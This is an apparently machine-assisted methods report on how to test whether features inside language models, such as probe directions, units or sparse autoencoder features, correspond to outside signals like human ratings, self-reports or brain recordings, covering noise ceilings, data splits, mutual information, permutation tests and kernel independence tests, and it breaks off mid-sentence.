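# Measuring correspondence between AI model internals and external behaviour without a known mapping

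## What is compared, and which part of the mapping is unknown

Anyone who runs a neural network can store every intermediate number it computes between input and output. Researchers often want to relate those numbers to something they can observe from outside, such as people's ratings of the same input, the model's answer, or a human brain's response. This problem is common in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, and neuroscientists faced it long before with living neurons. In both fields, researchers start without knowing how the two kinds of measurement map onto each other.

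### Activations, units, directions and learned features

Suppose a researcher runs a chat model on 1,000 customer messages to find out whether anything inside it varies with how angry each message is. The model is a stack of layers, each of which takes a list of numbers and computes a new list. Each number a layer produces is an activation, and the whole list is a vector. If the layer under study produces 4,096 numbers and the researcher keeps the vector from the last word of each message, the result is a table with 1,000 rows and 4,096 columns. Each row corresponds to one item, here a message, and each column is a unit, which many papers call a neuron. The whole table is the layer's representation of the messages. A second table has a single column, which holds the average anger rating that human readers gave each message. The mapping is the rule, if one exists, that turns a row of the first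 table into the matching entry of the second.

The simplest rule would be that one unit's activation rises with the rating. A direction is more general. It is a fixed set of weights, one per unit, and the weighted sum of a message's activations gives one number for that message. A single unit is the special case where one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. A direction can track anger closely even when no single unit does, because thousands of weak contributions can add up. Below, "feature" means any such quantity computed from the activations, though usage varies. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as a subspace of the (possibly transformed) activation space, and leaves open, pending further evidence, whether that subspace means anything to a person.

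Sparse autoencoders supply another kind of candidate. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained on the activations of the first. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes an encoder that turns the activation vector $h$ into a longer list of coefficients $z$, and a decoder that rebuilds the vector as $b + Dz$, where each column of $D$ is a direction and $b$ is a constant offset. Training lowers the reconstruction error plus a penalty that pushes most coefficients to zero. In the example, the autoencoder might rebuild a complaint about a late parcel from 50 directions out of 16,000, and one of the 50 might be active mostly on complaints. In an early demonstration, Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including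 ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. Ready-made autoencoders now exist for many models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides them for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Training optimizes only reconstruction and sparsity, so it doesn't guarantee that a learned feature corresponds to anything else.

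Researchers turned to autoencoders because single neurons looked unreadable. Many responded to seemingly unrelated inputs, which was usually explained by superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores the concepts as overlapping mixtures. Several teams have reopened the question in 2026. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that neurons in the MLP blocks of language models (the parts that process each word position separately) are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of MLP neuron activations in the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on every pass, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap report that a neuron contributes two unrelated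 concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread the classic evidence for superposition. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind is not convinced. According to the Hindustan Times article *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he worries that a neuron with one readable role may still do something else in combination with others. Units, directions and autoencoder features are therefore all plausible candidates for someone looking for anger in 4,096 columns, and a search through only one kind can miss a match in another.

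### Outside signals

An outside signal is any measurement on the same items made without reading the activations. Examples include the anger ratings, facts about the message (does it ask for a refund?), the model's behaviour (does it apologise, refuse, or pick one reply over another?), a reader's button presses or eye movements, and recordings of a reader's brain activity by functional MRI, electroencephalography or implanted electrodes.

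The behaviour being compared can also be the model's own report, such as a rating of its state on a numeric scale. Using these ratings as data is convenient but risky. In *Don't Ask* (2026), ratings changed as expected when researchers steered the model by adding emotion-related directions to its activations, so the ratings do depend on the internals. The study also used probes, which are small models trained to predict a signal from activations. A rating for one concept was often more strongly associated with the probe for a different concept than with its own. *When Models Examine Themselves* (2026) addresses the same problem in free text, examining whether a model's descriptions of its own processing track what it computes.

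### Three things that "no known mapping" can mean

Often the items are paired and only the encoding is unknown. The researcher has 1,000 vectors and 1,000 anger ratings and knows which goes with which, but not which unit, direction or learned feature represents anger, or in what form. The signal could rise steadily with the rating, or it could be U-shaped, high for furious and delighted messages and low for neutral ones. In the U-shaped case, an ordinary correlation would be near zero despite a strong relation. The researcher can instead test for statistical dependence of any form, then train a probe or search the features, and score the best candidate on messages not used for training or searching.

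The pairing itself can also be unknown. Suppose readers scored 1,000 messages on 20 qualities, and the message identifiers were then lost. This leaves a table of activations and a table of scores, and the number of ways to pair their rows has 2,568 digits. Columns of one table can't be correlated with columns of the other, because nobody knows which rows belong together. But the distances between rows within each table are still known, and two messages that are close together in the activations should also be close together in the scores. One can therefore search for the pairing under which the two sets of distances agree best. The Gromov-Wasserstein distance is one measure built for this. *Gromov-Wasserstein and optimal transport* (2025) explains that it needs only the relative distances inside each space, whereas the ordinary Wasserstein distance needs both sets of points in one common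 space. *It's a (Blind) Match!* (2025) applies matching without pairs to images and language.

Finally, a researcher may have found a direction without knowing what it means, or which end is which. This often happens with methods that look for a "truth direction" without labels. One such method takes pairs of inputs that differ only in whether the answer is true or false, subtracts the two activation vectors, and finds the axis along which the differences vary most. Reversing all the weights on that axis does not change how much variation it accounts for, so the calculation cannot show whether a high score means true or false. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) calls this the sign ambiguity and resolves it with a small labelled set, flipping the weights if the probe's AUROC (the chance that a random true item scores above a random false one) is below 0.5. *Three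 Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) likewise keeps whichever sign gives the higher AUROC.

Using labels to choose a direction's sign takes little supervision, a single bit according to *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026). The paper also notes that labels enter earlier, because writing true and false versions of a sentence requires knowing which is true. Flipping the sign turns an AUROC of 0.1 into 0.9 but leaves 0.5 unchanged. To learn whether a direction tracks truth or another property that correlates with truth in the test sentences, a researcher has to label that property too and compare.

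### What a match can support, from weak to strong

The same data can back claims of very different strength. For the 1,000 messages they run as follows.

| Claim | What it amounts to in the example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | Knowing the activations reduces uncertainty about the rating | The form of the relation |
| Decodability | A probe predicts the ratings of held-out messages better than chance | Whether the model does anything with that information |
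| Similar geometry | Messages that lie close together in the activations have similar ratings | Which units or directions are responsible |
| Unit-to-unit match | One particular unit or learned feature follows one particular rating | Whether that unit affects the output |
| Use by the model | Changing the feature changes the replies in the predicted way | Whether this holds for untested messages |

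The ordering is only approximate in the middle. A direction can encode the rating perfectly yet contribute so little to the overall distances that the geometry looks unrelated, and a model can use a code spread over thousands of units with no unit-to-unit match. The step to "use" differs in kind because it is the only causal claim in the table.

Joshi and colleagues describe that step with Judea Pearl's scheme, which sorts questions into associational (does A go with B?), interventional (does changing A change B?) and counterfactual (for this very input, would changing A have changed B?). Evidence of one kind does not justify claims of the next. In their example, if activations at some layer predict whether a model will refuse a prompt, a researcher may say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the model represents or computes refusal there, since earlier layers may encode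 some other concept that drives both the activations and the refusals. If overwriting the activations changes the refusal rate, that shows an effect of intervening there under the conditions tested. It does not identify a unique refusal mechanism or guarantee the same effect on new jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals).

A probe can decode a variable from a network's activations without identifying the directions the network uses. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) reports that linear probes fitted by ordinary least squares, with no penalty on large weights, put most of their weight on directions along which the activations hardly vary. The covariance of those directions with the target was no larger than sampling error would produce, and it failed to replicate on a fresh set of prompts. Swapping in values from other inputs along those directions did not change the output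 as it should if the network relied on them. A probe of this kind is therefore poor evidence about which directions the network uses, however well it scores. Lamsiyah and colleagues apply the same caution when grading evidence about autoencoder features. For the claim that a feature plays a role in the computation, they count co-activation as weak evidence and a targeted intervention with the predicted effect as moderate evidence. Stronger evidence must also account for the autoencoder's reconstruction error and for other pathways that could have produced the effect.

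### When a neural response represents something

Neuroscientists have long argued about when brain activity *represents* a property of the world. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2026) sorts the evidence they use under four criteria. In its example experiment, a person sees apples and decides whether to eat them, and the question is whether some neural response $r$ represents ripeness, $s$, as opposed to other properties $n$ such as colour or packaging. Three of the criteria use entropy $H$, the uncertainty about a variable in bits, and mutual information $I$, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another.

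- Sensitivity, $I(s;r)/H(s)$: how much of the variation in ripeness the response captures.
- Specificity, $I(s;r)/H(r)$: how much of the variation in the response goes with ripeness.
- Invariance, $1 - I(n;r \mid s)/H(r \mid s)$: whether, at a fixed ripeness, the response stays the same when other properties change.
- Functionality: whether later processing uses the response, for instance in the decision to eat.

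(Sensitivity and specificity here are not the true-positive and true-negative rates of medical testing.)

A unit can score differently on sensitivity and specificity. Suppose half the messages are angry and, independently, half are long. One unit takes the value 1 for short calm messages, 2 for long calm ones, 3 for short angry ones and 4 for long angry ones. Anger has an entropy of 1 bit, the unit has 2 bits, and they share 1 bit. Sensitivity is 1, so the unit's value shows whether each message is angry. Specificity is only 0.5, and invariance to length is 0. The correlation between unit and anger is about 0.89. Now suppose anger has four equally common grades and the unit only separates the upper two from the lower two. Sensitivity drops to 0.5 and specificity rises to 1, but the correlation is still about 0.89. Because correlation is symmetric, it cannot distinguish low sensitivity from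 low specificity.

Correlation is also weak evidence of invariance. A correlation between the unit and anger doesn't show whether the unit also responds to message length. Testing that requires varying length while holding anger fixed. Pohl and colleagues give the example of a species of apple in which the red ones tend to be ripe. A response that depends only on colour will look sensitive to ripeness until the experimenter tests ripe green apples. Failures of invariance have kept a dispute going about some neurons in the parietal cortex. These neurons respond to the number of objects in view, but in some studies their response also depends on the objects' size, and critics suspect that they encode a mix of quantities rather than number itself.

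Functionality is the criterion that correlation alone cannot establish. Activity can spill over from the area that handles ripeness into a neighbouring area with no part in the decision. The neighbour's activity will then correlate with ripeness and predict what the person eats, because activity in the ripeness area causes both. Similarly, a layer in the chat model may pass along a trace of anger that nothing downstream depends on. No amount of observation can rule this out, and the most direct evidence comes from intervening on the response itself. For example, when experimenters stimulated neurons in a motion area of the monkey visual cortex, the animals' reports of motion shifted towards the direction those neurons preferred.

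Pohl and colleagues do not rank their criteria or prescribe an order for testing them, so the weak-to-strong ordering in the table is not theirs. Work on language models has produced a shorter list with the same core. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses criteria that Harding proposed in 2023, including that a pattern of activations carries information about a property and that the system uses this information to perform its task.

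Sprevak and Fallon, in *Intro to the Symposium*, summarise two replies to an earlier version of the framework. John Krakauer and William Ramsey think that meeting the four criteria is not enough to make a state a representation. They argue that calling the state a causal mediator between stimulus and behaviour explains and predicts just as much, and that the word "representation" should depend on, for example, how higher-level operations use the state. Kenneth Aizawa objects that scientists may also posit a representation because it would best explain behaviour, without having measured any covariation. Krakauer and Ramsey's objection matters more for measurement, but a researcher can largely avoid it by claiming less. An experiment can support the finding that changing a feature changes the model's replies, whether or not anyone calls the feature a representation of anger.

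## Choosing and recording an independent signal

Before computing any correlations, a researcher has to decide where the signal comes from, how much noise to accept, where in the text to read the activations, how many items to collect and which of them to hold back for the final score. A poor choice can produce a false match or hide a real one.

### Where the signal comes from

A signal is independent if the researcher obtained it without any influence from the model. It can still be statistically related to the activations, and without such a relation there would be nothing to find. The 1,000 anger ratings qualify because the readers saw only the messages, so any relation between the ratings and the activations has to come from the messages.

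A correlation between the signal and the activations can still be trivial. Long messages may strike readers as angrier, and length also affects the activations, so anger ratings and activations would correlate even if the layer encoded nothing about anger. Researchers therefore record such properties of the items alongside the signal. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations*, scanned 102 adults on their first day of learning a small artificial language and tracked their learning for a week. When they compared the scans with models trained on the same language, they included stimulus length, the block of the experiment and an untrained model as competing explanations.

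Labels written by another language model are cheaper than human ratings, but the labeller was probably trained on much the same text as the model under study and may make the same mistakes. Labels written by the model under study aren't independent at all.

The model's own answer is the hardest signal to treat as independent, because the model computes it from the activations under study. Some causal path from activations to answer always exists, so finding one gives little evidence about any particular feature. The answer also depends on the rest of the prompt. In *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models*, Konrad collected reports about emotion-like states from three open models while intervening on their activations. With the intervention held fixed, worked examples from the wrong source shifted the reports towards that source's answers.

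### Noise and the ceiling it sets

Suppose a second panel of the same size rates the same 1,000 messages, and the two panels' averages correlate at 0.64. That correlation is the reliability of the ratings. (When researchers measure the same person twice, they call it test-retest reliability.) In the classical model of measurement error, noise shrinks a correlation as follows:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_x R_y}$$

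$R_x$ and $R_y$ are the reliabilities of the feature's activations and the ratings. A network gives essentially the same activations every time it processes the same text, so $R_x$ is about 1 and the ceiling is $\sqrt{0.64} = 0.8$. A feature that tracked true anger perfectly should therefore correlate at about 0.8 with these ratings, and a feature that correlates at 0.6 has reached three quarters of the ceiling.

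Averaging several readers' ratings raises the ceiling. If one reader's ratings have reliability $R$, the average of $k$ readers has reliability $kR/(1+(k-1)R)$. With $R = 0.3$, five readers give a reliability of 0.68 and a ceiling of 0.83, and twenty readers give 0.90 and 0.95. High reliability does not guarantee validity, because readers can agree while making the same mistake, such as reading capital letters as anger.

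Brain recordings are much noisier than ratings. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) matched single units of 12 language models to fMRI responses to 627 sentences. In each participant, they took the 10% of voxels (the small cubes of tissue that a scanner measures) that responded most selectively to language, averaged each voxel's responses over repeated presentations, and kept the 20% with the highest test-retest reliability. Even so, the matched units correlated with the voxels at only about 0.07 on held-out sentences. Without a noise ceiling, we can't tell whether 0.07 is a poor match or close to the best these voxels allow. Choosing voxels by reliability is legitimate because it uses only the brain data, whereas choosing those that best fit the model would be circular.

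### Which token to read

A model produces a vector for every token (a word or piece of a word), so a 200-token message yields 200 vectors per layer, but the reader gave the message only one rating. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) tested four ways to reduce the vectors to one: the mean, the maximum of each unit, the last token, and a weighted sum that favours some tokens over others. In GPT-style models, each token's vector can draw only on the text up to that point, so only the last token's vector can draw on the whole message. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared the last token with the mean and the maximum, and found it significantly better in 8 of 12 comparisons and never significantly worse. The comparison somewhat favoured the last token, because the study estimated its directions there and then applied them to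 the mean and the maximum.

"Last token" is also ambiguous in a chat model, where fixed markers follow the user's text. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), the final token was the same line break in every prompt. A probe trained there to separate short-term from long-term choices reached about 93% accuracy. Reading from the last token of the choice itself raised accuracy to 99.2% and increased the length of the vector extracted for steering from 2.62 to 30.30. The score alone would not have exposed the mistake, because 93% looks like a good result.

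### How many items, and how to split them

With 4,096 units and 1,000 messages, some weighted sum of the units will almost always reproduce the ratings exactly, even if the ratings are random numbers. Only held-out messages can show whether the fit reflects a real relationship. For a single feature chosen in advance, chance correlations mostly stay within ±0.2 on 100 held-out items and within ±0.06 on 1,000. An 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.07 requires roughly 1,600 held-out items. When the property is rare, the number of positive examples is the main limit. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* suggests that a handful may be enough to train a reliable probe, but five held-out positives give only a rough estimate of how often the probe will miss.

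These figures assume unrelated items, but turns from the same conversation are related. If they correlate at 0.5, 1,000 turns from 100 conversations, ten from each, carry about as much information as $1000/(1 + 9 \times 0.5) \approx 180$ unrelated items.

Related items distort the result more when they appear in both the training and test sets. *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) re-examined an influential study by Schrimpf and colleagues, which had reported that GPT2-XL accounted for 100% of the explainable variance (the part below the noise ceiling) in one brain dataset. Schrimpf and colleagues had assigned items to the two sets at random. In one of their three datasets, ten people read short passages one sentence at a time, so sentences from the same passage ended up in both sets. Brain signals at neighbouring moments resemble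 each other for reasons largely unrelated to the text.

To show how much the way data is split matters, Hadidi and colleagues built a baseline that contained no language. It gave similar vectors to sentences close together in a passage and unrelated vectors to sentences from different passages. Under random splits, it did about as well as GPT2-XL or better on all three datasets, and accounted for over 80%, over 50% and nearly 100% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in them. When they held out whole passages, sentences or stories instead, the baseline's score fell to zero. GPT2-XL's score also fell but stayed significantly above the baseline's.

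The choice of split changed the conclusions as well as the scores. On the passage data, GPT2-XL's early and late layers scored best with random splits, but its middle layers scored best with passage-level splits. Across layers, the correlation between the two sets of scores ranged from −0.60 to −0.86. Schrimpf and colleagues had also found that models that process text strictly left to right were the most brain-like. That advantage disappeared when Hadidi and colleagues held out whole passages and used the best token-pooling method for each model.

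*LITcoder* (2025) found the same inflation on two other fMRI datasets. Scores were substantially higher with shuffled splits than with contiguous blocks of time, and trimming the edges of each block reduced the leakage further.

Leakage can also occur across participants, when the same text appears in training and test data through different people's recordings. *Rethinking Cross-Subject Data Splitting for Brain-to-Text Decoding* (2023) found this in several ways of splitting the data. With three of these splits, fMRI decoders scored the same when the researchers shuffled the input brain signals, so the scores did not depend on those signals. With a split that kept any text from appearing in both sets, shuffling the input lowered the score sharply.

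The remedy is to hold out whole groups, each being the largest set of items that share something other than the property of interest. For the anger data, this could mean keeping all messages from one customer, along with any near-duplicates, in the same split. The layer and token should also be chosen using only the training data.

### When the question changes the state

Asking a model to rate itself raises a further problem, because the question becomes part of the input. Asking people to report an emotion can change their body's response to it. In *Don't Ask*, Nicolas Martorell and Bruno Bianchi measured the equivalent effect in eight open chat models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. For each model, Gemini 2.5 Flash played the user in 100 ten-turn conversations on different topics, 40 of them written to provoke a particular state. The four states studied were wellbeing (sad to happy),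 interest (bored to interested), focus and impulsivity.

At every turn they copied the conversation, added a question such as how happy the model was "right now, from 0 to 9", and recorded the answer. The question never entered the real conversation, so it could not affect later turns. They computed the rating as the average of the digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, because the most likely digit hardly varied.

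For each state they also built a probe, a direction in the activations that separates responses written under opposite instructions (to be a sad or a happy assistant, for instance). They read it in three places:

- Before the question, averaged over the model's latest response.
- After the question, at the token where the answer begins.
- At the token where the next response begins in the undisturbed conversation, which shows the state at a comparable point without the question.

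Eight models and four states make 32 model-state pairs. Among pairs with a positive and significant association, the probe explained on average 2.0% of the variance in the rating before the question (13 pairs) and 13.6% after it (19 pairs). Averaging only over significant pairs inflates both numbers, which were 1.0% and 8.4% over all 32 pairs.

The rating question also moved the probe score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations from its level in the undisturbed conversation. On average, the scores moved towards sad, bored, distracted and impulsive. A question about the length or formality of the last response had nearly the same effect. However, the rating was associated mainly with the state that its own question produced. The wellbeing rating was clearly associated with the wellbeing probe read after the wellbeing question (a slope of 0.33 standard deviations of rating per standard deviation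 of probe), but barely with the same probe read after the length question (0.07). Asking how the model had felt while writing its last response did not recover the earlier state either, since no association with the pre-question probe exceeded 0.11.

The rating was also not specific to its state. It was most strongly associated with its own state's probe in only 9 of the 32 cases, against 8 expected by chance. In the 3-billion-parameter LLaMA, the focus rating had a slope of 0.67 with the wellbeing probe and 0.03 with the focus probe. Larger models did no better on specificity or on the link between the rating and the state before the question.

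#### What steering added

Martorell and Bianchi then added each probe's direction to the activations while the model read the conversation and answered. The rating moved the expected way in 25 of the 32 pairs and the opposite way in two. Moving from negative to positive steering raised the rating by 2.1 points for wellbeing and by about one point for the other states. In two of the models, they compared these effects with those of 20 random directions of the same length. The probe's direction beat all 20 for three states in the 3-billion-parameter LLaMA, but for only one in the 1-billion version.

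The timing of the steering mattered most. In the 3-billion-parameter model, steering only up to the question moved the probe score by at least nine standard deviations, but it shifted the rating by 0.04 points or less for three of the states and by 0.81 points for focus. Steering from the question onwards reproduced 68% to 104% of the full effect. These results are stronger evidence than the weak correlations are that the rating mostly reflects what happens during the question and the answer.

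#### How far to trust the probes

All of this depends on the probes, which *Don't Ask* validated in three ways. First, a separate model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, compared pairs of responses steered in opposite directions and picked the intended one between 63% and 97% of the time (median 82%). Second, the model being tested rewrote its responses inside the conversations after being told to sound, for example, as happy or as sad as possible. When the instruction was removed, the probe still scored the two versions in the right order in all 32 pairs, significantly so in 31. Third, the probe's score at the token that opens a response agreed with its average score over that response in most pairs, though only moderately (median correlations of 0.32 to 0.45).

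These tests show that the probes follow the tone of what the model writes, but not whether they follow anything more like a state. Martorell and Bianchi themselves cite work showing that emotion probes respond to the emotions of any character in the text.

The size of the shift may also partly reflect the length of the expected answer. The instructions that defined "bored" included keeping responses minimal, and every rating question required a bare number. Interest showed the largest average shift, 5.3 standard deviations towards bored, but some of that may come from the probe detecting an upcoming one-digit answer. The check on opening tokens used only ordinary responses, so it does not rule this out.

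The finding has also changed between versions of the paper. An earlier version, with 40 conversations in the 3-billion-parameter LLaMA, reported correlations of 0.40 to 0.76 between the rating and the probe reading before the question. The later version has more conversations, new topics and a differently scaled probe, so it's unclear which change removed the relation. The models are small by current standards, and the study used a single question format.

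### What to fix in advance

A researcher who writes down the following before looking at any results will avoid most of these problems:

- The source of the signal, and every route by which the model's activations or outputs could have influenced it.
- The signal's reliability and the ceiling that follows from it.
- The layer, the exact token and the way of pooling, or a rule for choosing them on training data alone.
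- For self-reports, whether the claim concerns the state before the question or after it. A claim about the state before it needs activations recorded before the model reads the question.
- The group that stays whole in every split, such as a passage, a conversation or a customer.
- The number of such groups, and the smallest correlation they can reveal.

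## Testing for dependence with mutual information

A researcher who has recorded activations and a signal for the same items can test whether the two are related before working out how. Mutual information suits this test because, unlike correlation, it detects any form of dependence, and its value stays the same if the activations or the signal are re-encoded without losing information.

### A measure that ignores the labels

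Take the 1,000 customer messages again. Call a message angry if its rating is above the median and calm otherwise, and call a unit high or low on a message by the same rule. Suppose the counts come out like this:

| | Calm | Angry |
|---|---|---|
| Unit low | 400 | 100 |
| Unit high | 100 | 400 |

If the unit had nothing to do with anger, each cell would hold about 250 messages. Mutual information compares the share of messages in each cell, $p(x,y)$, with the share that unrelated variables would put there, $p(x)p(y)$:

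$$I(X;Y)=\sum_{x,y}p(x,y)\,\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

Each cell of 400 adds $0.4\times\log_2(0.4/0.25)=0.271$, and each cell of 100 adds $0.1\times\log_2(0.1/0.25)=-0.132$. The total is 0.278 bits. For continuous variables, probability densities replace the shares and an integral replaces the sum. Either way, mutual information is zero only if the variables are independent.

If the unit is instead low on angry messages and high on calm ones, the two rows of the table swap. The correlation changes from 0.6 to −0.6, but the mutual information stays at 0.278 bits because it is the sum of the same four terms in a different order.

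The same holds for any relabelling that can be undone. If $g$ is one-to-one, then $I(X;g(Y))=I(X;Y)$, so a researcher can measure the dependence without first guessing the code. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) builds on this theorem. Rules that can't be undone can change the value, but the relation may still be detectable. For example, a unit that is high at both extremes of mood has the U-shaped relation that an ordinary correlation misses. If furious, neutral and delighted messages are equally common, the unit and the mood still share 0.918 bits.

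Mutual information's invariance to one-to-one transformations is a drawback when X is a whole layer. Rotating the activation vector is one-to-one, so the mutual information between the layer and the ratings is the same whether one unit tracks anger or thousands of units track it jointly. Worse, a network computes its activations without randomness, so if no two messages produce the same vector, the vector identifies the message and the layer has exactly as much information about the rating as the text does. This is true even if the layer scrambles the text so badly that no practical probe could recover the anger.

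### What caps the number of bits

Applying a function to a variable cannot increase the information it shares with another variable. This is the simplest form of the data-processing inequality, written $I(X;g(Y))\le I(X;Y)$ for any function $g$. A unit, direction or autoencoder feature is computed from the full activation vector, so it can't share more bits with the ratings than that vector does. The last token's vector can still gain information from one layer to the next, because attention brings in information from earlier tokens. Across layers, the inequality applies to the vectors of all the tokens taken together.

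Mutual information also can't exceed the signal's entropy, because knowing the activations can't remove more uncertainty than there was, so any estimate above that limit must be wrong. An even split between angry and calm has 1 bit of entropy, and the unit in the table captures 28% of it, a fraction Pohl and colleagues call sensitivity. A ten-point rating scale has at most 3.32 bits, and less if readers use some grades more than others.

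### Why simple counting overstates the answer

The arithmetic above treats observed shares as true probabilities. This does little harm with about 250 messages per cell, but it overestimates the mutual information when the messages are spread over many cells.

Suppose the researcher cuts a unit's activation into 50 levels, keeps the ten-point ratings, and fills the resulting table of 500 cells with 1,000 messages. Let the unit and the rating be completely independent. Chance will still leave some cells with five messages and others with none, and the formula reads every such departure as dependence. For a table with $R$ rows and $C$ columns, the average excess is roughly

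$$\frac{(R-1)(C-1)}{2N\ln 2}=\frac{49\times 9}{2\times 1000\times 0.693}\approx 0.32\text{ bits}$$

That is more than the 0.278 bits of the real relation in the small table, where the same formula gives an excess of 0.0007 bits. The formula is an approximation that assumes well-filled cells, and with two messages per cell the true average is nearer 0.37 bits. The excess is inversely proportional to the number of items, so it also distorts comparisons between layers recorded on samples of different sizes.

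### The permutation test

Because unrelated variables can produce a third of a bit, the useful comparison is between the observed value and the values that chance produces in the same setting. A permutation test generates those values from the data:

1. On the training messages, settle everything open to choice: the layer, the token, the feature, the number of levels and the statistic $T$, which could be the counted mutual information.
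2. Compute $T$ on the held-out messages with their true ratings.
3. Shuffle the ratings among the held-out messages and leave the activations where they are. Each side keeps its own distribution, but the pairing is now random. Compute $T$ again.
4. Repeat the shuffle $w$ times and count the number $b$ of shuffles whose $T$ is at least as large as the original.
5. Report $p=\dfrac{b+1}{w+1}$.

In the example with 500 cells, the shuffled tables average about 0.37 bits, so an original value of 0.38 is unremarkable and one of 0.6 is strong evidence of dependence. The shuffled tables have the same counting bias as the real data, so the bias needs no separate correction.

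The 1 in the numerator stands for the true pairing, which is one of the arrangements that would be equally likely if the variables were independent. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the formula is exact when every shuffle gives a distinct arrangement and none reproduces the original. Leaving out the 1 is a common mistake. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) reports that most published p-values from permutation tests are too small by about $1/w$, and that many software packages can return exactly zero. With 999 shuffles, the formula cannot give a p-value below 0.001. A researcher who tests thousands of units needs far smaller p-values or a correction for many tests, which this report covers with the search for matching features.

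Shuffling also assumes that the items are interchangeable. If each customer wrote ten messages in a similar mood and style, both the ratings and the activations will be similar within a customer. Shuffling single messages destroys that similarity, so the shuffled scores come out too low and the test reports dependence too often. The researcher can instead shuffle each customer's ten ratings as a block.

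### Kernel tests, which need no bits

The statistic $T$ doesn't have to be an estimate of mutual information. A popular alternative is the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion, or HSIC. It works on similarities between items. One function, the kernel $k$, scores how similar two messages' activations are, and another, $l$, scores how similar their ratings are. For $m$ messages this gives two $m\times m$ tables, $K$ and $L$. The researcher centres $L$ by subtracting each row's mean and each column's mean and adding back the overall mean, then multiplies the two tables entry by entry and averages:

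$$\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}}=\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}\,\tilde L_{ij}$$

where $\tilde L$ is the centred table. The result is large when messages with similar activations also tend to have similar ratings. For suitable kernels, the underlying quantity is zero exactly when the two sides are independent. In the two-by-two table, with kernels equal to 1 for two messages in the same category and 0 otherwise, HSIC is the sum of squared gaps between observed and expected shares, $4\times 0.15^2=0.09$. Swapping the labels leaves it at 0.09.

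*Learning Representations for Independence Testing* (Xu, Liu and Sutherland, 2024) compares such tests with tests built on mutual information. HSIC's practical advantage is that a simple average estimates it well, with an error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt m$ for a fixed bounded kernel. HSIC also gives a lower bound on mutual information, since $\mathrm{HSIC}/(2\nu^2)\le I$ if the product of the two kernels never exceeds $\nu^2$, with $I$ in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits). For the table, the bound is 0.045 nats, or 0.065 bits, and the true value is 0.278 bits.

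The weak point is the choice of kernel. A standard choice is the Gaussian kernel, in which similarity falls with distance at a rate set by a bandwidth, usually the median distance between items. Any reasonable kernel will detect any fixed dependence given enough data, but the amount needed can be impractically large. Xu and colleagues imagine drawing two independent numbers and then copying the fifteenth decimal place of one into the other. The two are now dependent, but a kernel based on ordinary distance would practically never detect it. Irrelevant dimensions cause a milder form of this problem. In one of their examples, two variables have a dependence plainly visible on a plot. A kernel with the median bandwidth detected it clearly when the data had 4 dimensions, but had difficulty once noise had raised the number to 10 or 15. The problem is worse for a fixed kernel applied to 4,096 units,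 most of them unrelated to anger.

The kernel for a test based on the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) can be learned. A neural network is trained to find a representation that makes HSIC large relative to its standard deviation, because a higher ratio makes the test more likely to detect a real dependence. The researcher then runs the permutation test on held-out data. Learned HSIC tests generally outperform the alternatives on difficult problems, including tests that maximise a mutual information bound. Their drawback is that the messages used to train the kernel, for example half of them, are not available for the test.

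### Estimating the number of bits

Comparing how much information each of two layers shares with the ratings, or computing sensitivity and specificity, requires a numerical estimate of mutual information. Counting gives a usable estimate for small tables, and several families of estimator exist for continuous activations.

**Nearest neighbours.** The standard version comes from Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, in *Estimating Mutual Information*. For each message, find its $k$ nearest neighbours when distance takes in both the activation and the rating. Then count how many messages fall within the same range on activation alone ($n_x$) and on rating alone ($n_y$). The estimate in nats is

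$$\hat I=\psi(k)+\psi(N)-\frac1k-\big\langle\psi(n_x)+\psi(n_y)\big\rangle$$

where $\psi$ is the digamma function (close to a natural logarithm) and the angle brackets average over messages. If the two sides are strongly related, a message's neighbours on one side are also its neighbours on the other, the counts stay small, and the estimate is high. For independent variables it comes out at zero apart from random fluctuation, so it avoids the bias of counting.

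In *A robust estimator of mutual information for deep learning interpretability*, Piras, Peiris and colleagues (2023) propose estimating mutual information by fitting a mixture of Gaussian distributions to the data, then refitting it to resampled versions to get an error bar. On 200 samples from distributions with known mutual information, the estimator was fast and close to the true values, though biased in places, for example at correlations near 0.4. They used it to find which physical quantities went with the internal variables of networks trained on dark-matter simulations and astronomical spectra, a task similar to matching units to ratings.

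**Critics.** MINE, NWJ and InfoNCE all train a second network, the critic, which takes an activation vector and a rating and returns a score $T$. Training pushes scores up for true pairs and down for mismatched ones. The first two estimators are

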